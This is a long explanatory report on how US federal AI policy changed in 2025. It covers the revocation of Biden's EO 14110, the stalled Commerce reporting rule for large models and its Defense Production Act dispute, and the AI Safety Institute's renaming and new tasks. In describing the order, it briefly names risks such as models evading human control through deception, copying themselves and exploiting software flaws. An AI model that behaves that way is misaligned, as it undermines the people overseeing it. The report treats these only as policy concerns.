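# US federal AI safety reversals in 2025 and the durability of bridging measures

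## What was reversed in 2025 and what it means for a policy to survive

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the main US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). His predecessor, Joe Biden, had issued it in October 2023 as an executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced AI models. Some other Biden-era measures continued, including a program that gives researchers access to computing power.

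The uneven result raises the practical question of whether the way a government presents an AI policy affects how long it lasts.

### The 2023 order and the three acts that undid it

Biden's Executive Order (EO) 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), starts from the view that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 actions that it assigned to over 50 federal bodies, in eight areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership.

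Safety and security alone accounted for 27 requirements. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing AI systems. He told the Energy Department to develop tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. He also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence, to require companies to report to the government on their largest models.

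Much of the safety work depended on the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". A model qualified if it was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), worked across a wide range of contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The first two are ordinary defence concerns, while the third reflects a worry about AI itself.

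Trump undid EO 14110 in three steps. The first was EO 14148 of 20 January 2025, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked a long list of orders and memoranda. The White House's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* gives their number as 78. EO 14110 is item (ggg) on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programs, the border and climate policy, not AI. The list also includes orders on the president's council of science advisers and on succession at the Agriculture Department, which have nothing to do with protecting people from a dangerous technology. So the revocation on its own is weak evidence that EO 14110 was revoked because of talk of risk.

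The second step came the same day. In the White House's *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025), Trump told agencies not to propose or issue any rule until a Trump appointee had approved it, to withdraw rules awaiting publication, and to consider a 60-day delay for published rules that had not taken effect. The freeze covered guidance documents and proposed rules as well as final ones. Incoming administrations have regularly taken such measures since Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025).

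Only the third step, EO 14179 of 23 January, was about AI. The order describes earlier AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and calls for systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). Section 5 ordered three presidential advisers to review everything that agencies had done under EO 14110. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy in section 2, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Where a change would take time, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

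EO 14179 also called for a plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) counts over 90 federal actions in it, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), criticises EO 14110 for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". But it also gives the renamed institute a series of testing tasks and keeps the computing program for researchers.

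### What revocation leaves standing

Revoking an executive order cancels its instructions to agencies, but it does not undo what they did while the order was in force or remove powers they hold from other sources. *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, a January 2025 explainer from Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes through the consequences case by case. The organisation had campaigned to put the AI Safety Institute into law, so its hopes for the institute deserve some caution, but its legal distinctions are useful.

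Documents that agencies finished before the revocation still stand. NIST had already published a generative AI companion to its risk management framework, and the revocation did not withdraw it. An agency can still withdraw or rewrite such a document, but that takes a separate decision.

A new administration can stop unfinished rules without arguing against them. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud computers, and another in September 2024 on reports from AI developers. It had finished neither when Biden left office, so the new administration's freeze halted both.

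Bodies with a legal basis separate from a revoked order can continue. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST under powers it already had, though the institute launched within days of EO 14110 and many people thought the order had created it. Its staff could keep working until told to stop. The computing program, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, was in a weaker position because EO 14110 had mandated it. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected existing projects to continue until the pilot's planned end in January 2026, but thought new ones might not start.

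The same principle held in a small case outside AI policy. EO 14110 had amended a 2015 order in which President Barack Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. When Trump sent Congress the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) in March 2025, the covering letter stated that EO 14110 had been rescinded and that the 2015 emergency "remains in effect".

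### How hard each legal instrument is to undo

Six kinds of instrument carry the measures at issue. From easiest to hardest to undo, they are:

1. An executive order. Orders do not lapse when a president leaves, but a successor can revoke one at once and without consulting Congress, as Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains.
2. A memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB can replace its own memos, though somebody has to draft the replacement.
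3. A proposed rule. It binds nobody yet, so a new administration can kill it by doing nothing. What remains is a public text and a file of comments that a later administration could pick up.
4. A final rule. To repeal one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that will hold up in court.
5. An appropriation, that is, money that Congress has set aside by law for a purpose.
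6. A statute. Only a later statute can change it.

The first three are only loosely ranked, because one official's decision can end any of them. A policy set by executive order, for example, can be reversed repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes how George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post notices about union membership in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed the policy in 1993, George W. Bush reversed it again in 2001, and Obama reversed it once more in 2009.

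A policy becomes much harder to reverse once it is a final rule. Courts treat even the suspension of a final rule as a kind of repeal, so an agency cannot simply postpone it forever. To change course, the agency has to explain why, address the factual findings behind the old rule, and consider people who had relied on it. However, the requirement to take comments does not apply to rules on military or foreign affairs, to rules on grants and contracts, or where an agency shows "good cause" for speed. Congress can also use the Congressional Review Act to cancel a recent rule by a fast-track vote and bar the agency from issuing anything substantially the same.

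When EO 14110 was revoked in January 2025, it was unclear what would happen to final rules that stemmed partly from it. In the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth named two rules that it could not tell were affected: a Commerce Department rule on the export of AI technology and a health department rule on algorithms in medical software. A rule's legal force comes from the statute behind it, though, so revoking the order that prompted a rule does not by itself repeal the rule.

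The fifth place, for appropriations, is the most doubtful. Appropriations rank so high because making one takes an act of Congress. But they usually expire unless somebody renews them, while every other instrument on the list stays in force until somebody removes it. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes a strong presumption that provisions in spending laws last a single fiscal year. In one case, a federal appeals court read a ban on certain housing funds as covering only 1999, even though the ban included the word "hereafter". Courts also generally refuse to review how an agency divides a lump sum, so a program without its own line in the budget depends on the goodwill of the agency's leaders.

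Since 2025, funding from Congress has also become a weaker guarantee that money will be spent. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* describes impoundment, the withholding of money that Congress has appropriated, "on a massive scale" under the second Trump administration, and says Congress has largely let it happen. In August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025), Trump asked Congress to cancel nearly $5 billion of foreign aid, none of it for AI, so late in the fiscal year that the money would probably expire while the administration held it back. According to a companion Congressional Research Service analysis, OMB considers this lawful, but the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, disagrees.

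Policies are most durable in statute, so advocates of a program often seek to codify it, or write it into law, so that a president can no longer abolish it alone. Richards gives the example of sanctions on Russia, which began as executive orders but which the president can now lift only through a procedure set by Congress. A modest example in AI policy is the legal definition of "artificial intelligence" in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, which comes from a law that Congress passed at the start of 2021. Biden used that definition in EO 14110, as did Trump in EO 14179.

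### The claim and its terms

The claim under test is that measures are more likely to survive a change of administration when their backers present them as neutral capacity (testing, standards, access to computing) than as protection against AI risk. If this is true, people who worry about AI would often do better to ask for a measurement laboratory than a safety regulator, even where the staff would do much the same work. If it is false, asking for the laboratory would mean giving up a clear public statement of why the work matters without making the work more likely to last.

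A bridging measure is a policy that people with different views of AI risk can support for their own reasons. The AI Safety Institute was one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead a campaign to write the institute into law, says more than 45 companies, universities and other groups joined, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. Presumably some wanted protection from dangerous models and others wanted a common standard for evaluating their products.

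Three ways of presenting a measure need separate names:

- Risk framing presents it as protection against harm from AI. Biden did this in EO 14110 with the statement that gaining AI's benefits "requires mitigating its substantial risks".
- Neutral-capacity framing presents it as building government knowledge, standards or infrastructure, with no claim about danger. The Action Plan's proposal to develop "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models" is an example.
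- Security framing presents it as defence against hostile states, cyberattacks or weapons. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, picks out a passage of this kind, on the possibility that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks".

Security framing needs a separate category from the other two. It is not neutral, because it makes a claim about danger, but almost every administration accepts the danger it describes. Counting every surviving security measure as a success for neutral framing would settle by definition whether neutral framing helps measures survive. In practice the categories overlap. The same Action Plan presents evaluations as a way to measure performance in one passage and as a guard against national security risks in another. It also calls for research on AI control on the grounds that nobody fully understands how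 these systems work, which is close to what safety researchers say.

Framing seldom varies alone, which makes its effect hard to isolate. The 2023 reporting requirement was framed around risk, but it also rested on an executive order, relied on a use of the Defense Production Act that some Republicans in Congress considered improper, would have taken companies' time and required them to disclose confidential information, and never became a final rule. The NAIRR pilot was framed around capacity, but it also gave away resources and imposed no requirements on AI developers. Both outcomes are consistent with the claim that framing affects survival, but they are equally consistent with framing making no difference. Legal basis, burden on industry, funding and outside events could also explain them, and only cases in which these explanations predict different outcomes can distinguish between them.

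A decision to keep a program can also influence how it is described. From 23 January 2025, every official with a program to defend knew it would be judged on dominance, competitiveness and security, and a sensible manager would have rewritten its description to suit. A neutral description from later in 2025 may therefore be a sign that someone had already decided to keep the program, so the framing that counts as evidence is mostly what a measure had before the transition.

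### Five parts of durability

"Did it survive?" is too blunt a question for most of these measures. Durability has five parts, and a measure can keep some and lose others:

- Legal authority: what entitles the government to do this, and who could take the entitlement away?
- Function: does anyone still do the work, such as testing models or collecting reports?
- Resources: are there money, staff and computers for it?
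- Public output: do results still appear where outsiders can read them?
- Independence: can the staff reach and publish a finding that the White House or a large company would dislike?

A body can keep its name after it stops functioning, because abolishing it takes a visible decision that people object to, while leaving posts empty or issuing nothing draws little attention. Sometimes a policy is announced but never carried out. Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week as president, but the Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that it was still open. A document can also keep its title while its content changes. The Action Plan directed NIST to keep its AI Risk Management Framework but remove the references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

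A policy can also lose its name but keep its function, if the name is what a new administration objects to. The word "safety" in the AI Safety Institute's title had become associated with the previous administration, while the ability to test AI models is useful to any government. In January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that the institute would at least be renamed, with an emphasis on innovation and American leadership. Five months later it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

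Public output is the easiest of the five to observe, and therefore the easiest to overrate. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit as of 27 August 2026, divided the plan into 103 recommendations. It found seven complete, 54 partly carried out and nine in progress, and it could not verify the other 33 from public sources. The record was strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. Steady publication shows that someone is working, but it is weaker evidence that anyone uses the results. A lack of publications may mean that the work has stopped or only that it is secret. Output also does not prove independence. The renamed center's evaluations listed by the Wilson Center are all of Chinese models, and Washington would have welcomed critical findings about those.

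All of this evidence comes from a single change of administration, the only one since these measures began, when a Republican succeeded a Democrat in January 2025. The outcomes of a dozen programs cannot be treated as independent trials, because the same advisers, with the same dislikes, decided most of them. The events of 2026, including the return of government review of AI models before their release, happened within one administration. They show how officials can change their minds in office, but not what a successor would keep. Trump's own AI measures have not yet been through a change of president.

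## The reporting requirement for large AI models

The reporting requirement was the main duty that EO 14110 placed directly on AI developers. It drew Republican opposition within two months and ended with the order in January 2025. This is mixed evidence for the claim that neutral framing protects a measure. Biden presented the requirement as a safety measure, which fits the claim. But the Commerce Department drafted the permanent version as a survey of the defence industry, a routine kind of data collection, which should have given it some protection if the claim is right.

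### Who had to report, and what

In section 4.2 of the order, as the White House issued it, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from AI companies. The duty fell on any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. Such a company had to tell the federal government, on an ongoing basis, about:

- its current and planned training of these models, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
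- who owned and held each model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model), and how the company guarded them;
- how each model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke flaws or dangerous behaviour, and what the company did about the results.

NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any such tests they had run on whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, use software tools to influence real or virtual events, copy or spread itself, or make it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons.

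Separately, any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

Biden required companies only to report. They did not have to run extra tests or get approval to train or release a model.

The power to require reports came from Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA). Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Congress specified that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 order, EO 13603, had already delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which gave it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. BIS must usually keep the answers confidential. A company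 that refused to answer risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

### How large a model or cluster had to be

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends partly on what the model can do, which a company cannot know for certain before training it. Biden therefore set default thresholds for computing power, which a company can estimate in advance. The reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters whose machines were in a single data center, had network connections of over 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. The Secretary of Commerce could change these numbers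 after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence.

A rough calculation shows what 10^26 means. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust it. For a model with a trillion parameters:

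6 × 10^12 × tokens = 10^26, so tokens ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

A model with a trillion parameters would reach the reporting threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters would need ten times as many. These figures count a multiplication combined with an addition as two operations, as BIS later specified. If BIS had counted them as one, a developer could have trained the trillion-parameter model on about 33 trillion tokens before having to report.

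A cluster at the reporting threshold, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach the 10^26 operations that make a model reportable. This assumes that it achieves 40% of its peak, or 4 × 10^19 operations a second, because real clusters run well below their peak. At that rate, it would pass the biological threshold in about 42 minutes. A company with a cluster half as large would not have to report the cluster, but in about two months it could train a model that it would have to report.

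### From a survey to a proposed rule

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the first collection at a Stanford event in January 2024 (law firm Akin, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government*, 2024). On 26 January, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

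According to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), the companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The announcement did not name the companies or describe their answers. That is unsurprising because the reports were confidential, but it means outsiders cannot judge how complete the reports were or whether anyone in government used them.

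Biden had ordered information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not supply. BIS therefore proposed a rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects in section 4.2. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company with nothing new above the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing BIS.

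BIS kept the main threshold for models but changed the others:

| Threshold | EO 14110 default | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training, models in general | More than 10^26 operations | Unchanged |
| Training, mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster, theoretical peak | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20, ignoring the higher speeds possible when chips skip zeros |
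| Cluster, network speed | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Cluster, location | A single data center | No such condition |

Raising the minimum network speed in the cluster definition would exclude some clusters, while dropping the condition about location could bring in machines spread over several sites.

Few companies would have had to report at first. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and noted that the training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work.

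BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the thresholds and the safe storage of the data. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that thresholds based on computing could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The first objection is sound, since computing is only a proxy for what a model can do. The second is less convincing at 10^26 operations, which only very rich developers could afford, although some of them also release their models openly.

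In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez argued that the reports would help the government understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems. The bureau also argued that a fixed quarterly schedule would give it timely information while letting companies plan ahead.

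The Biden administration had 101 days left when comments closed, and it did not finish the rule. Trump's regulatory freeze then stopped it. At the time, Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form because Republicans objected to using the Defense Production Act. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has since formally withdrawn the proposal, though this makes little practical difference.

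### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Republicans had attacked the requirement long before BIS drafted the rule. In December 2023, Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, considered its scope very broad and thought it "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise". By late January, days before the first deadlines, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were trying to stop the requirement, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024).

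Khan was right about what companies had to do. McMorris Rodgers's worry about where the requirement might lead was also reasonable. Mayer Brown's lawyers expected the reports to inform later regulation, possibly including more licensing controls on AI.

The legal objection is that the reporting requirement does not fit the DPA's purpose. Mehra (2025) made this case at length in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that the government could obtain the goods it needed for defence, and presidents have since used it for minerals, an oil pipeline, weapons parts and vaccines. Mehra argued that the disclosures Biden required had nothing to do with producing, stockpiling or buying anything, and that Biden was treating AI as a "speculative future threat".

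Representative Jay Obernolte made a similar argument in June 2024, telling Raimondo that the Act was meant for wartime and that AI developers "have nothing to do with our defense supply chain". She answered that modern defence depends on AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the requirement, included the exchange in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) and added that there was no shortage of AI to remedy.

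Others objected that Biden was doing Congress's job. The record of a House hearing opens with the complaint that Congress "wisely has not authorized" the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. Chilson (2024), a technology policy analyst, testified that a president may direct how the government uses AI, but that Biden had gone far beyond this by making private companies hand over sensitive business and technical information. Democrats at the hearing where Chilson testified praised Biden for acting while Congress failed to, according to The Washington Times (2024). This supports having a policy, but it does not address whether the DPA allowed this one.

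The better reply relies on the text of the Act, which explicitly authorises studies of industry and covers preparation in both peacetime and war. Its definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and it treats the international competitiveness of American industry as relevant to defence. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, also judged that the Act's application to AI "can be substantial".

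BIS used this text to connect AI developers with the defence supply chain. It argued that makers of military vehicles, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need more powerful ones to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know how many companies could supply such models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

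On this reading, the government had a good case for asking who could build large models and how well they protected them, but a weaker one for collecting test results on self-replication, because the link to military suppliers is more remote. Mehra's argument also has a gap, because some of the aims she attributes to the reporting duty, such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination, come from the general statements of purpose at the start of EO 14110. The purpose stated in section 4.2 itself is to ensure that safe and reliable AI is available, including for national defence and critical infrastructure. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

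In February 2026, Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act much more forcefully than Biden had. His target was Anthropic, an AI developer that had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Biden had used only the power to gather information, whereas Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the government make companies accept contracts. He calls this "an enormous escalation" and finds it ironic that Republicans had described Biden's milder use as overreach. The administration therefore cannot have had a settled objection to applying the Act to AI, though earlier critics of Biden's use may still have been sincere. Mehra, for one, also criticised Trump's use of the Act to keep meat-processing plants open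 during the pandemic.

Congress has shown little interest in abolishing the power to collect information. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend them to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. The powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but in October CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the administration was planning to use DPA funding to increase fuel production. Because of the 2025 lapse, even a finished reporting rule would have rested on an authority that temporarily expired during Trump's first year back in office.

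### The rule on foreign cloud customers

The Commerce Department's other unfinished rule, on foreign customers of US cloud companies, began with Trump. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, he ordered the department to propose rules for these companies as part of the response to foreign cyberattacks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

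Biden added AI training to this project in section 4.2(c) of EO 14110. A cloud company would have to report when a foreign customer used its servers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and the training run, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information. By default, the requirement covered a model if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster above the size threshold. Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act rather than the DPA. That act gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency, and Biden used the emergency over cyberattacks that Obama had declared in 2015.

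The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two orders in one proposal in January 2024, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains. Cloud companies would have to report a training run if they knew of it or were aware that it was highly probable. According to a BIS summary, they and their foreign resellers would also have to check customers' identities, as companies in some other industries already do, and the government could restrict malicious users' access.

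Unlike the reporting requirement, this rule had a clear security purpose, was aimed at foreigners, and took its identity checks from one of Trump's own orders, which the revocation of EO 14110 did not affect. It stalled anyway when the freeze came. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as unfinished in March 2025, and its later status is unclear. Two months is too short to show that the new administration had rejected it, but security framing and a Republican origin were not enough to get an unfinished rule through the transition without delay.

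### Why the requirement ended

The reporting rule did not survive, although it looked neutral. BIS proposed to add it to its existing regulations on "Industrial Base Surveys—Data Collections" and to use a paperwork approval it already held for surveys of important industries. Estevez presented the rule as a continuation of the bureau's long history of such surveys.

This is only weak evidence against the claim that neutral framing protects a measure, because officials did not keep the framing neutral. Section 4.2 is headed "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI". BIS announced the rule with references to dangerous capabilities and weapons, and much of its legal case was about national security. A month later, the Commerce Department celebrated its power to compel developers to report "especially safety test results".

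The neutral version also came late, in September 2024. Critics had been attacking the requirement for nine months, and Republicans had already promised in their July platform to repeal EO 14110. A change of wording could hardly have altered opponents' views by then.

Most of the critics' objections were not about the language of risk. McMorris Rodgers feared a system of permissions, Obernolte thought the law did not fit, and Chilson objected to forcing companies to give up sensitive information. Mehra did complain about speculative threats, but as part of an argument about the limits of the statute. Framing the requirement as a study of the defence industrial base may even have helped the critics, who could answer that most AI developers were not defence suppliers and that nothing was in short supply.

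The fact that the requirement was mandatory explains the opposition better, although the paperwork was light. BIS still surveys industry, and in November 2026 it and the Defense Department, by then known as the Department of War, announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers, Newsroom America reported. That is more than 30 times the highest number of companies BIS expected the AI rule to cover. The difference is probably what companies expect to happen next. The 2026 survey is meant to find barriers to 3D printing in the defence industry, so a manufacturer might hope for help, whereas an AI developer that reported dangerous capabilities had reason to expect more regulation.

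The rule was easy to stop because it was not yet final. If it had been, the new administration would have had to repeal it, which might have delayed the end of the reporting duty but probably would not have prevented it, given the promise in the platform.

The requirement's dependence on a single order best explains the timing. The revocation of EO 14110 immediately cancelled the instruction to collect reports, but BIS kept the power to collect them. It had also cited the DPA and EO 13603 as authority for the rule, and both remained in force. The day after the revocation, BIS could legally have sent AI developers another survey like the one from January 2024.

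The reporting duty ended with the order, but that does not explain why the new administration chose not to replace it in 2025. Framing could have influenced that choice, as could a wish to spare American AI companies a burden. The latter fits both the critics' objections and Trump's complaint in EO 14179 about barriers to innovation. The public record is not enough to separate the two motives. The government's interest in knowing about new models later returned. EO 14409 brought back pre-release review in 2026, while reporting duties reappeared in bills in Congress and in state laws.

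## How the AI Safety Institute's tasks changed when it was renamed

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), like the reporting requirement, came from the Biden administration, but it survived the revocation of EO 14110. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of tasks. The list included much of the institute's old work and several tasks that the Biden administration had never assigned it.

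### Why the institute outlived EO 14110

The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that it was acting at Biden's direction and that the institute would support the department's duties under EO 14110. But the institute rested on the department's own powers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation explained, so revoking the order removed one of the institute's purposes but did not abolish the institute.

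The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Trump's AI order, EO 14179, did not address AISI's future. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that the institute had about 30 staff. For over four months, they had no clear instruction to stop or continue their work.

The reporting requirement also had a legal basis outside the order, but reporting would stop unless somebody ordered a new survey, whereas AISI would keep working until somebody closed it.

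Congress had not written the institute's tasks into law, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could replace them with a press statement.

### The first mandate and the 2024 testing agreements

The department's founding announcement put AISI in charge of the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and "address known impacts".

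The mandate also covered harms largely unrelated to weapons or cyberattacks. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists reducing algorithmic discrimination and supporting privacy-preserving AI as parts of it. AISI was to work with civil society as well as companies and universities, and NIST (2023) said it would share test methods with organisations in allied countries. A consortium of outside groups that NIST set up around the institute had about 280 members a year later, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

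The institute could not require companies to submit models for testing, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do so in August 2024. Under the terms in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, AISI would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. AISI and each company would research how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. AISI also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The Commerce Department said the institute had completed a pre-release test of a new advanced model by late October.

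AISI's name framed it around risk, but its backers had also used neutral-capacity framing from the start. At the launch, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would build on NIST's long history of developing standards, and the 2024 announcement placed it in a tradition of measurement science more than 120 years old. Because the institute entered the transition with both framings, it is a poor test of either one alone.

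### What Lutnick kept, dropped and added

Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd description of AISI, because its agreements with companies were voluntary.

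The statement gives the center six tasks. The table compares them with what AISI was asked to do in 2023 and what it agreed with companies in 2024.

| Area of work | AISI, 2023–24 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Evaluate capabilities, limitations, risks and impacts | Lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security | Kept, with a narrower purpose |
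| Agreements with developers | Voluntary, with access before and after release | Voluntary, with no mention of timing | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Not named in the founding announcement, which refers to "emerging AI risks" | Named as the focus of testing | Kept and given priority |
| Guidelines and standards | Safety, security and testing | Security, plus voluntary industry standards | Kept, without "safety" |
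| Work with other agencies | Evaluations and testbeds | Evaluations, with defence and intelligence agencies among the partners | Kept |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Nothing | Dropped |
| Discrimination, privacy and other wider harms | Included | Nothing | Dropped |
| Relations with other countries | Share test methods with allies | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of AI standards | Replaced |
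| Foreign AI models | Nothing specific | Study their capabilities, adoption, security flaws and political influence | Added |

The word "safety" appears in the statement only in the institute's old name. Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

The new name fits neutral-capacity framing, but most of the center's tasks are justified by security or competition with other countries. Standards and innovation alone would give it no special reason to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in Chinese software.

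Seven weeks later, Trump's AI Action Plan gave the center the additional tasks of studying the most advanced Chinese models and publishing evaluations of them. NIST's summary of the plan also mentions investing in biosecurity, preparing the government to respond to AI incidents, and keeping the government at the forefront of testing for national security risks. The department renamed the center again in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks nearly word for word, with "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

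The center also continued to write guidelines. In early 2026, it used NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* to ask for comments on a draft about automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

### The evaluations of Chinese models

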